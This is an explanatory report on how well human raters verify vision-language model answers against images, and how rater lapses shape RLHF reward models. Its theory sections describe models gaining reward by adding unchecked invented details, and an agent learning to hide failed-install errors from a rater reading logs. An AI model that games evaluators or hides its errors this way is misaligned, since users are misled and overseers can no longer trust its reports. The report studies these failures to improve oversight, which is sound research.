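# How reliably human raters check AI answers about images

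## What a rater has to check when the evidence is a picture

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about screenshots. Developers train and rank the models partly on human preferences, which they collect by showing a person an image, a question about it and two written answers, and asking which answer is better. The people who choose are called raters (also annotators, labelers or crowdworkers).

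Rating rewards accuracy only if raters check answers against the picture. A fluent, detailed answer can still contain visual hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support. Raters can seldom recognize these from the wording alone. There is little direct evidence on how reliably raters catch them, or on whether raters do worse than people who check claims against a text. Much of the relevant research studied other groups, such as radiologists or raters of text-only answers.

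### From a choice to a trained model

Models are usually trained on human choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) extended this method from text-only models to vision-language models. They trained a model on example conversations about images, sampled answers from it, and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or about 30 cents each. The instructions prioritized honesty, so raters first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations about the image, and judged which was more helpful or less incorrect only if the two tied. Each comparison yields a preference pair, meaning two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one.

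The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a version of the vision-language model that outputs a single number instead of text. The original model then answered about 72,000 questions, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the original model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No rater judged the answers in this last stage, so the rewards depended on what the reward model had learned from the 10,000 choices, including the raters' bad habits.

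The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the choices people make reflect those strengths with some noise, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For an image *I*, a question *x* and two answers *y₁* and *y₂*, with *r* as the score, the probability that a rater prefers *y₁* is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid I, x) = \frac{e^{r(I,x,y_1)}}{e^{r(I,x,y_1)} + e^{r(I,x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_1) - r(I,x,y_2)\big)$$

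where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, a gap of 1 means 73% for the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training runs the formula in reverse. It starts from the choices raters made and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable, by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) averaged over all pairs. *BaseReward* (2025), a more recent recipe for multimodal reward models, uses the same loss.

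If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' reward scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether those raters studied the image or just liked the prose. The formula includes the image as an input to the reward model, but it has no term for whether the rater looked at it. Random rating errors only shrink the gap, but a habit that many raters share, such as favoring detail, shows up in the scores as quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much current practice treats noise as signal. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. There may be no fact to check in a judgment of harm, but the color of an object in a photograph usually is a fact, so a wrong label there is more clearly an error.

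This procedure has several variants. Direct preference optimization trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it depends on the same labels (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026)). For one recent benchmark, *You Only Judge Once* (2026), raters ranked eight models' answers to each prompt from best to worst. The developers of Seed1.5-VL, a production model, had raters compare several answers on a five-point scale, with rankings from a reward model already filled in as guidance (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025)). The pre-filled rankings save time, but a hurried rater may simply accept them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses no human preference labels, on the grounds that they are expensive and can disagree with each other.

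### Two descriptions of a cat

An item from *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a set of preference pairs for testing AI judges, shows what a rater has to check. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study of such judges, reprints it. The prompt asks for a description of a photograph with "meticulous attention to detail". The plainer answer describes a black cat with white fur around its belly, sprawled on the keyboard of an open laptop. The richer answer describes the cat lounging on the laptop, with a white patch on its chest and its ears attentively perked, and says its fur contrasts sharply with the silver computer, but the laptop is black.

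The benchmark's label favors the plainer answer, and Zou and colleagues treat it as a human preference. Human checkers endorsed the label, but it may not have started as a rater's vote. Li and colleagues took many of the benchmark's pairs from existing datasets, where some labels came from AI models or from deliberately corrupted descriptions.

Taken apart, the two answers contain nine image-grounded claims, meaning statements that a rater can confirm or refute only by looking.

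| Claim or quality | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A black cat is on a laptop | Both | The image |
| The cat is sprawled on the keyboard | Plainer | The image |
| The screen is open | Plainer | The image |
| There is white fur around the belly | Plainer | The image |
| There is a white patch on the chest | Richer | The image |
| The laptop is silver | Richer | The image (false) |
| The fur contrasts sharply with the computer | Richer | The image (fails if the laptop is black) |
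| The ears are perked | Richer | The image |
| The cat is attentive | Richer | The image, plus some interpretation |
| Amount of detail | Richer has more | The wording |
| Relevance to the request | Both relevant | The wording |

Zou and colleagues also divide the usual judging criteria by whether a rater needs the image. Raters need it to judge accuracy, but they can judge helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail from the answers alone. The more detailed answer wins or ties on every criterion that can be judged from the text, and the prompt did ask for detail, so a rater who never looked at the photograph would have a reasonable basis for choosing it.

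Comparing the two answers with each other does not help much either. They disagree about where the white fur is, so a careful rater might check the fur. But the plainer answer gives no color for the laptop, so the comparison gives the rater no reason to question the word "silver" in the other. To catch that mistake, the rater has to check the laptop's color against the picture.

### How a picture differs from a text as evidence

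A rater who checks a claim against a document can search for a name, find the sentence and quote it. For some text tasks, developers even supply the documents. The rating interface in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), for example, shows retrieved reference notes beside the candidate answers. A rater can't search a photograph this way, and must work out what would make the claim true, find the right region and compare. The rater can't quote the evidence afterward either, and can only point at a region or write a new description that someone else would have to check. Sun and colleagues had a similar problem with their reward model, which sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. They gave it text captions of the images, which in effect turned picture evidence into text evidence, though this helps only with what the captions mention.

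A rater can confirm that there is a dog in a photograph by finding one, but refuting the claim in principle takes a scan of the whole image. Li and colleagues tagged 895 pairs by type of error. Of these, 59% involved whether an object existed, 21% recognition (of text, scenes, positions or faces), 8% attributes such as color and 7% counting. Small AI judges had consistently got these pairs wrong, so the figures don't show how often each error occurs in ordinary answers. In an example from Zou and colleagues, an AI asked for the name of a park supplies one and adds that it is inscribed on a bench, but no name is visible. To be sure of that, a rater has to inspect the bench and perhaps the rest of the scene.

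People rarely search that thoroughly, often for good reason. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) gives the example of someone looking for a pepper grinder that is not in the kitchen. Checking the floor would be foolish, because pepper grinders are almost never there. This shortcut works less well for objects invented by a model, which may place them anywhere. People are also bad at remembering where they looked. In an experiment the paper describes, observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 spots they thought they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked. The observers were not raters, but the result suggests that a rater could sincerely report having checked a picture and be mistaken.

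To check a count, a rater also has to keep track of which objects they have already counted. In one VL-RewardBench item, the question is how many flags line a street. One answer is 27, and the other is that there are too many to count. The label, which had passed human verification, marks 27 as the better answer, although Zou and colleagues point out that the true number is clearly much higher. A precise figure may look like the result of careful counting, and recounting a crowded row of flags is tedious enough that raters can miss the error.

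Some errors are small. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *MM-RLHF*, a dataset of 120,000 preference pairs, that even skilled raters struggle to tell long or specialized answers apart because the mistakes are in a few particular spots. Zooming in helps only if the image has enough detail. Li and colleagues removed images with poor quality or resolution from their benchmark, which makes its labels cleaner but leaves out a difficulty that raters would presumably face when checking answers about ordinary users' photographs.

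Other claims can't be settled from the image. While piloting *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) found raters questioning whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the image did not clearly show which. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major, objective errors and major omissions, and agreement among raters rose. But someone must now decide what counts as major, and a rater could reasonably decide either way about a detail like a silver laptop.

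Many visual claims can be checked at a glance, such as the color of the laptop, so pictures are not always harder to check than text. Sun and colleagues show a photograph of a parked motorcycle and ask whether its rider is a man or a woman. A rater can see at once that there is no rider, so any answer that picks a sex is wrong. In a study that Wu and Wolfe review, radiologists who saw chest X-rays for only a fifth of a second still classified about 70% correctly, compared with near-perfect performance when they had unlimited time. These were experts looking at familiar kinds of image, and in similar work with mammograms, radiologists could sense that something was abnormal without being able to say where. Text can also be slow to check. The claim that a long contract never limits liability is also a claim about absence, and a word search will miss an unexpected phrasing. The type of claim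 may well matter more than whether the evidence is a picture or text.

### The cost of checking

An answer's verification burden is the time, attention and skill a rater needs to establish whether its claims are true. The burden grows with the number of claims, so a more detailed answer usually takes more work to check. Skill can be the largest part of the burden. For example, Yasunaga and colleagues recruited experts at $250 an hour for questions on college-level subjects and mathematics.

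The reported times vary widely. Li and colleagues needed about 65 seconds per pair to verify a label and classify the error. Zhang and colleagues give two averages for a single question with long answers, one over 8 minutes and the other 6, but their raters scored and ranked several answers and wrote down reasons. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which studied text-only answers, paid 5 cents per item and expected each to take 20 seconds. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show that images take longer, and the 20 seconds was expected rather than measured. Five cents for 20 seconds is $9 an hour. At that rate, the 30 cents that Sun and colleagues spent per comparison would cover two minutes, which is more than enough for the cat but far too little for the long items in MM-RLHF.

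### Not looking, missing and discounting

Suppose a photograph shows a black laptop and a rater picks the answer that calls it silver. The rater may not have checked the color, or may not have looked at the photograph at all. The rater may also have looked at the laptop and missed the error, or noticed it and preferred the livelier description anyway. All three cases produce the same label and push the reward model in the same direction, but they need different remedies. More time or better incentives might get a rater to look, and a zoom tool might help one who looks and misses the error, but none of these would do much about an error the rater noticed and chose to forgive.

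Radiology has a well-established scheme for classifying missed findings by where the radiologist looked. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine applied it to lung nodules in early eye-tracking work on chest X-rays. They counted a miss as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if it came within 2.8 degrees for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports the traditional view that the three types are roughly equally common across several kinds of image, so the exact split shouldn't be relied on heavily even within radiology.

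Even experts can look at something without noticing it. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla inserted into the final case. Their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

The scheme fits raters imperfectly. A radiologist must look at the X-ray, but a rater can compare two answers from the text alone. A radiologist who makes a decision error wrongly concludes that a spot is harmless, whereas a rater who discounts an error has correctly judged the claim to be wrong but given the mistake little weight. Eye tracking can't distinguish these two cases because both involve a long look at the right place, but asking raters separately about correctness can. Raters for Multimodal RewardBench's general categories marked each answer correct or incorrect before saying which was better,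 so a rater who prefers an answer they marked incorrect to one they marked correct has visibly discounted the error.

Whether a rater is wrong to discount an error depends on the instructions. Under Sun and colleagues' rules, choosing the description with the silver laptop over one with fewer errors is clearly a mistake. Zhang and colleagues asked for a final ranking that weighs faithfulness to the image together with helpfulness and ethics, so a rater could decide that a fuller description outweighs one wrong color.

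Studies of text-only answers suggest that length and assertive wording sway raters. The expert raters in *Style Over Substance* (2023) put factual accuracy first, yet they consistently rated longer answers as more helpful. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors and that assertive wording sways raters' judgments of whether a statement is true. Assertive wording can keep a rater from finding an error in the first place, because a rater who already believes a confident sentence has little reason to check the picture. This is easy to mistake for discounting, where the rater notices the error but gives it too little weight.

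## Theory: what a model gains when raters rarely check the picture

Suppose a vision-language model has an accurate description of a photograph and could add one more claim, such as the color of a laptop. The claim makes the answer look more informative, which raters tend to like. It may also be false, but that lowers the answer's score only if a rater checks the claim, notices the error and holds it against the answer. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the gain from adding the claim trades off against the risk of a lower score.

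### The break-even error rate

Let *b* be what the added claim earns in apparent informativeness, measured in reward score, and let *e* be the probability that the claim is false. A rater checks it with probability *s*, and a rater who checks a false claim notices the error with probability *d*. A noticed error costs *L*. Adding the claim pays on average when

$$b > e \times s \times d \times L$$

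so the break-even error rate is b/(s × d × L). Take b = 0.1 and L = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that raters who notice nothing wrong pick the answer with the extra claim about 52.5% of the time. A noticed error brings that down to about 29%.

| Chance that a rater catches a false claim (s × d) | Average score change from a false claim | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
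| 1.0 | −0.9 | 10% |
| 0.8 | −0.7 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

When raters catch 80% of false claims, a model raises its expected reward by adding claims as long as fewer than one in eight of them is false. When raters catch 30%, the model breaks even if a third of the added claims are false. When they catch only 10%, it breaks even on average even if it makes up every added claim.

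Every error harms the user, including those no rater would have caught. If each error does 1 unit of harm and each extra claim adds 0.1 units of benefit, extra claims help the user only when fewer than 10% are false. Lax checking therefore harms users when the error rate is between 10% and the break-even rate. It does no harm when 5% of claims are wrong, because the model would gain from adding those claims even under careful raters.

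*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar rule for questions with a single right answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. A penalty of 9 points puts the threshold at 90%. In the first row of the table, a false claim also loses nine times what a true one earns. When raters catch only 30% of errors, this ratio falls to 2 and the required confidence to 67%. In the last row the ratio is zero, as in the right-or-wrong scoring most benchmarks use, where guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining.

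None of this requires a model to plan or to know that it is misleading anyone. The training signal only has to make the behavior more probable, which is all that Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) mean by "incentivized" in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*.

Because *s* and *d* differ between claims, the calculation also suggests that training should do least to discourage errors that are slow to check or easy to miss. Errors such as wrong counts and small invented objects should therefore accumulate. A remark that the picture can hardly disprove, such as calling a cat attentive, carries almost no risk of a penalty, and neither does padding. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared captions from two models and found that one model's were seven times as long as the other's but contained only 1.35 times as many factual claims. If raters reward length itself,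 a model can gain *b* without risking a false claim.

### When looking is worth a rater's time

The probability *s* is partly the rater's choice. Looking is worthwhile for the rater only if

$$q \times v > c$$

where *q* is the chance that looking changes the verdict, *v* is what a right label is worth to the rater, and *c* is the cost of looking. At $9 an hour, a minute of inspection costs 15 cents. If it would change the verdict in one pair out of ten, a right label has to be worth more than $1.50 to the rater. A flat payment per comparison adds nothing to *v*, because the rater earns it either way. What remains is conscientiousness, interest in the work, and any bonus or penalty that depends on accuracy. A two-second glance costs only half a cent, so the same rater might reasonably check the color of a laptop and skip a count of flags.

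The chance *q* also depends on the models. If a rater starts by judging from the wording, looking at the picture changes the verdict only when the better-sounding answer is the worse one. This should happen less often as models make fewer errors, so raters have less reason to look, and the errors that remain get less scrutiny. Any effect of rare errors on how well people search would add to this.

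Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyze a similar choice for a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. They assume that checking has diminishing returns. In one version, the chance of detecting an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where *s* is now the effort spent and α is the worker's skill at checking. If some amount of effort finds half the errors, doubling it finds three quarters. They prove that very small differences in skill can lead to sharply different behavior, including accepting the AI's work unchecked, even though every worker in the model is rational and unbiased. The result only partly applies to raters, who can't choose to do the task alone, but it shows that a rater who skips the picture isn't necessarily careless or confused.

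*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that buys labels but can't observe the raters' effort. In one variant, an uncommitted rater labels at random. That variant doesn't fit a rater who reads both answers but ignores the image, because this rater consistently leans toward whichever answer sounds better.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

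The calculation so far leaves out raters who reject true claims. Signal detection theory covers both kinds of mistake. Here the "signal" is a visual hallucination. Flagging a false claim is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a true claim is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate is s × d.

The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a rater tells false claims from true ones, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the rater wants before flagging anything. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a perception study, uses the standard formulas:

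$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The *d′* and *c* here are unrelated to the *d* and *c* above. A higher *d′* means the rater discriminates better, and a higher *c* means the rater is more reluctant to flag.

A rater who flags 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones has almost the same sensitivity as one who flags 50% and 5%, with *d′* at about 1.68 and 1.64. The second rater misses far more errors because they flag claims less readily, with a criterion of 0.82 compared with 0 for the first. A zoom tool is meant to improve sensitivity, but the second rater may only need an instruction to be stricter. A rater who never looks at the image and finds no clue in the wording flags true and false claims equally often, so their *d′* is zero.

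A high criterion for flagging claims can be sensible. Suppose missing a false claim is as bad as flagging a true one. If 10% of claims are false, the ideal rater flags a claim only when the visual evidence is more than nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If half the claims are false, the ideal rater flags a claim whenever the evidence favors "false" at all. An ideal rater will therefore miss a larger share of an accurate model's errors than of a less accurate model's.

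False alarms also penalize true claims, which changes the break-even rate to (b/L − F)/(H − F). For the reluctant rater, with H = 0.5 and F = 0.05, that is 11%, compared with 20% if the same rater never raised a false alarm. For the stricter rater, extra claims lower the expected score even when they are certainly true, because a 20% chance of a false alarm subtracts more than the 0.1 that the claim adds. A model trained on such raters would learn to be terse. A developer can't tell from preference labels alone which kind of rater it has.

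### Training on what raters believe

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the more general case in which raters see only part of what an AI system did. The system produces a sequence of states with true value *G*. The rater sees only an observation of that sequence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which sequences could have produced it. The rater then compares two observations by the expected value of *G* under that belief, with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley–Terry model.

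Standard RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything. It therefore credits each sequence with *G*obs, the value that the rater expected from the observation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and with unlimited comparisons training favors the policy with the highest average *G*obs, written *J*obs, when it should favor the one with the highest average *G*, written *J*. Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence:

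$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Overestimation error is how much the rater overestimates the sequence, and underestimation error is how much the rater underestimates it. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its *J*obs are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its *J* are both lower, which means it gives up real value to make a better impression.

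Their main theorem compares a suboptimal policy that training would select with a truly optimal policy that it would not. If each sequence always produces the same observation, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because *J*obs equals *J* plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The selected policy has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J* than the optimal one, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

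Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors favor it by at least as much as it loses in true value. They also show that a monitor that criticizes the system's full record can remove this advantage only if the expected penalty from verified criticism exceeds it, which is a more general form of the break-even condition.

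In one example from Lang and colleagues' paper, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a software package called CUDA, while the rater reads the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the error message subtracts a further *r*. With *r* = 5, a visible failure has a total value of −4 and a hidden one −9. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values that log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. This is higher than −4, so training favors hiding errors, and the rater overestimates the value of each hidden failure by 8 points.

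The agent benefits from hiding errors as long as the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. In simulations with a synthetic rater, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where the formula predicted. A companion example shows overjustification, in which a package installs silently when all goes well, but a rater who distrusts silence pushes the agent to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Similarly, a vision-language model might describe where every object is to satisfy suspicious raters when the user wanted a short caption.

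### Does a rater with the picture on screen fit?

The theory best fits a rater who reads the two answers and never looks at the image. The text is then the observation, and the image is the hidden part of the world. Raters who glance at different spots from one pair to the next fit less well, because the theorem assumes that the same situation always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues also exclude systems that tell the rater what happened, as a model does when it describes a picture. Counting the written answer as part of the state formally avoids this problem, but the theory then explains little about how persuasive wording changes a rater's beliefs.

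In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) allow for a rater who has full access to the evidence but can't judge it properly. They describe each outcome by its features and let the features the rater believes are present differ from the real ones. Suppose an added detail adds 0.1 to an answer's value and a false claim subtracts 1. The claim that a black laptop is silver then has a true value of −0.9, but a rater who believes it scores it at +0.1. This model seems to suit image rating better, although the paper is about raters who lack the capacity to judge rather than raters who could look but don't. In a similar early case with real visual evidence, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of it.

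In the theory, much depends on what the rater believes about the policy. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, *J*obs would equal *J* and the problem would disappear, even if they observed nothing. Raters who have learned that a model often invents details could discount its details accordingly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences, so such beliefs do affect labels. This does not establish that raters of image answers hold accurate beliefs about the model.

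Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't compute expected values in this way, though they regard the assumption as optimistic. Their argument also covers direct preference optimization. But the theorem applies only when training selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. That has to be measured, and some of the evidence comes from text and code, where *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that time-limited evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after RLHF.

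### When detail goes with accuracy

Favoring detail is a reasonable shortcut if detailed answers also tend to be accurate, as they may be when a stronger model recognizes more in the picture and writes more about it. Detail and accuracy can conflict, but *ReflectCAP* (2026) reports a captioning method that improved both factual accuracy and coverage across eight vision-language models. Raters who chose its captions for their detail would often have chosen the more accurate caption too.

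However, training changes what a single model adds to its own answers, so the relevant error rate is that of the next claim it would add, not the average over the whole answer. In captions from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found that the share of false object mentions rose from about 4% in the first claim to 18% in the fourth and later ones. With the illustrative numbers, raters would discourage those late claims if they caught 80% of errors but reward them if they caught only 30%.

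Part of the rise may come from the order in which models mention objects. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that small, inconspicuous objects tend to come late in a caption and are harder to recognize. When the researchers prompted for small objects first, hallucinations could appear earlier. This is a problem for the shortcut, because an object that is hard for the model to recognize is probably also hard for the rater to check. If so, the claims with the highest *e* would also have the lowest *d*.

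A correlation between detail and accuracy in the rated pairs may also disappear during training. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to more detailed answers, the trained model can add more detail than it can get right.

### What an audit changes

Suppose raters catch 30% of false claims and the break-even rate is 33%. The developer has an expert recheck a random 5% of answers, and the expert finds every error. If the expert's verdict replaces the rater's, the expected penalty for a false claim rises from 0.3 to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335, and the break-even rate falls only to 30%. If instead each error the expert finds carries an extra penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 0.3 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8, and the break-even rate falls to 12.5%. This has the same effect as raising *L* from 1 to about 2.7 on every error the raters catch.

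Nearly all of the effect comes from the heavy penalty, which is awkward to impose. The developer would have to either audit answers during reinforcement learning or give audited pairs extra weight when training the reward model, which would then have to generalize from few examples.

Audits can also target the raters, which raises *s*. A rater who notices 80% of errors when looking at the picture, but catches only 30% overall, is looking for three claims in eight. If that rater looked every time, the break-even rate would fall to 12.5% without any change in *L*. But random audits are a weak incentive. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), a study of how to reward graders for effort, notes that the incentive shrinks in proportion to the chance of a spot check. In the earlier example, where a minute's look cost 15 cents and changed one verdict in ten, auditing 5% of labels would require a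 penalty of more than $30 for each wrong label.

Golden questions, which are test items with known answers mixed into the work, can do better if the developer picks them well. Liu and colleagues recommend items with highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary ones. For image rating, the wording should also favor the wrong answer, since otherwise a rater who never looks at the image will pass. If 5% of items are such golden questions and looking always reveals the right answer, the penalty only has to exceed $3. Even so, Liu and colleagues find that the benefit of adding test items grows slowly, because raters adjust their effort to the test.

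Heavier penalties on the model may also partly defeat their purpose, because they can lead raters to check less. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. At equilibrium, where neither gains by changing behavior, the probability of a check equals the solver's gain from a misleading answer divided by the difference in its reward between passing and failing an audit. Doubling that difference halves the checking and leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. That share depends on the auditor's rewards. If catching a bad answer earns the auditor 1, each check subtracts 0.2 from the auditor's reward and false alarms carry no penalty, 20% of answers are bad. Halving the subtraction to 0.1 lowers that share to 10%. This equilibrium is generally unstable, and raters working through a fixed batch can't react so quickly. Still,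 the analysis gives a reason to make checking easier as well as penalties harsher.

### More than one rater

If raters' errors are independent, several raters can catch what one would miss. When each has a 30% chance of catching a false claim, the chance that at least one of three catches it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With five raters, it is 83%. The break-even rates would be 15% with three raters and 12% with five.

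These figures assume that a single objection triggers the full penalty. Under a majority vote, at least two of three raters must notice the error, which happens only 22% of the time, and the break-even rate rises to 46%. Majority voting catches more errors than a single rater only when each rater catches more than half of them. Averaging the votes makes the labels less noisy but leaves the expected penalty about the same as with one rater. A developer who wants to benefit from independent raters should therefore recheck an answer whenever one of them objects, and accept the extra false alarms.

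It is also doubtful that raters' mistakes are independent. All the raters read the same fluent sentence and have trouble finding the same small object. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points to another shared cause, since people who think an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it inappropriately. If every rater misses the same 70% of errors, a hundred raters catch no more errors than one rater does. Paying raters for agreeing with one another could make this worse, because people who judge only by the wording can agree without looking at the picture. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) compares such payments with spot checks against trusted answers.

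## Laboratory experiments: how people check sentences against pictures and text

Whether a model gains from inventing details depends on how often raters look at the picture and how often they notice a false claim when they do. Psychologists have studied both for more than fifty years, but mostly with students or radiologists, and with pictures much simpler or much more specialized than the ones raters see. Their experiments can show which mistakes people tend to make, and sometimes why, but they are a poor guide to how often paid raters make them.

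### From a sentence to a verdict

Clark and Chase (1972) timed people as they judged whether a sentence such as "star isn't above plus" was true of a picture with one symbol above the other. According to their abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, the timings from four experiments fitted a four-stage process in which people turn the sentence into a simple proposition, turn the picture into the same format, compare the two and respond. Each stage adds to the total time. People were fastest when the sentence had no negation, and faster with "above" than with "below".

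Carpenter and Just (1975) modeled the comparison stage in more detail. *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships* (MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews, 1978) explains their model and tests it on 70 students. Suppose the sentence is "plus is not above star" and the picture has the star on top. According to the model, the reader stores the sentence in layers, with "plus on top" at the center and the negation around it. The reader stores the picture as just "star on top", because a picture contains no negation.

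The reader then compares the two codes from the center outward. "Plus" doesn't match "star", so the reader marks that mismatch as settled and starts again. On the next pass, the negation has no counterpart in the picture code. This is a second mismatch, so the reader restarts again. The last pass finds no new mismatches. Two mismatches cancel out, so the sentence is true, whereas a single mismatch would make it false. Under this model, negation slows the reader because each restart repeats earlier comparisons.

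MacLeod and colleagues let each student read the sentence for as long as they liked and then replaced it with the picture. The times below are measured from when the picture appeared, and in the examples the star is on top.

| Sentence | Correct response | Extra comparisons in the model | Average time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | True | 0 | 773 ms | 7.0% |
| Plus is above star | False | 1 | 972 ms | 7.9% |
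| Star is not above plus | False | 4 | 1,195 ms | 9.8% |
| Plus is not above star | True | 5 | 1,172 ms | 13.2% |

The averages fit the model fairly well, at about 80 milliseconds per extra comparison. But under the model, true negative sentences should have been the slowest, and here they were slightly faster than false ones. According to *Verifying negative sentences* (Breheny, 2020), studies have often found slower responses to true negatives, and attempts to explain the difficulty of negation by context have not satisfactorily accounted for this pattern.

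MacLeod and colleagues traced the discrepancy to differences between students. The model fit 43 of the 70 students well. Another 16 seem to have turned the sentence into a mental picture before the real one appeared. They spent 2.6 seconds on the sentence and 0.65 seconds on the picture, compared with 1.7 and 1.2 seconds for the larger group. Negation had no measurable effect on their picture times. These 16 students had also scored higher on a test of spatial ability at least two years earlier, but not on a verbal test.

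Raters may be less likely to picture the claim first, because they usually have the answer and the image on screen together. Tversky (1975) predicted that people would keep a sentence in verbal form when it appears alongside the picture, and MacLeod and colleagues report that the results matched this prediction.

Negation added only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to the judgment, a trivial delay for a rater who can spend a minute or more checking a preference pair. The 9.5% error rate is more striking because these students had only two symbols to look at, although they were hurrying.

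The experiments also leave out most of a rater's work. *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension* (1976), a critique of Carpenter and Just, argues that these models describe, at best, how people verify sentences they have already understood against pictures they have already perceived. A rater who reads that there is no name on a park bench spends a fraction of a second processing the word "no" and the rest of the time inspecting the bench.

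### Errors that are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed four times as large a share of targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Later experiments found the same effect with simpler displays, such as a letter T among Ls. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the miss rates of untrained people can reach 40% or more when targets appear in 10% or fewer of displays. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers became less likely to notice road hazards when these were rare.

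There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets, and they don't apply equally to raters. One is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold. People inspect less of the display before they answer "absent", so they respond faster and miss more. A rater paid per comparison has an extra reason to quit early. Another explanation is that people get bored or their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. That should apply to anyone who rates answers for hours.

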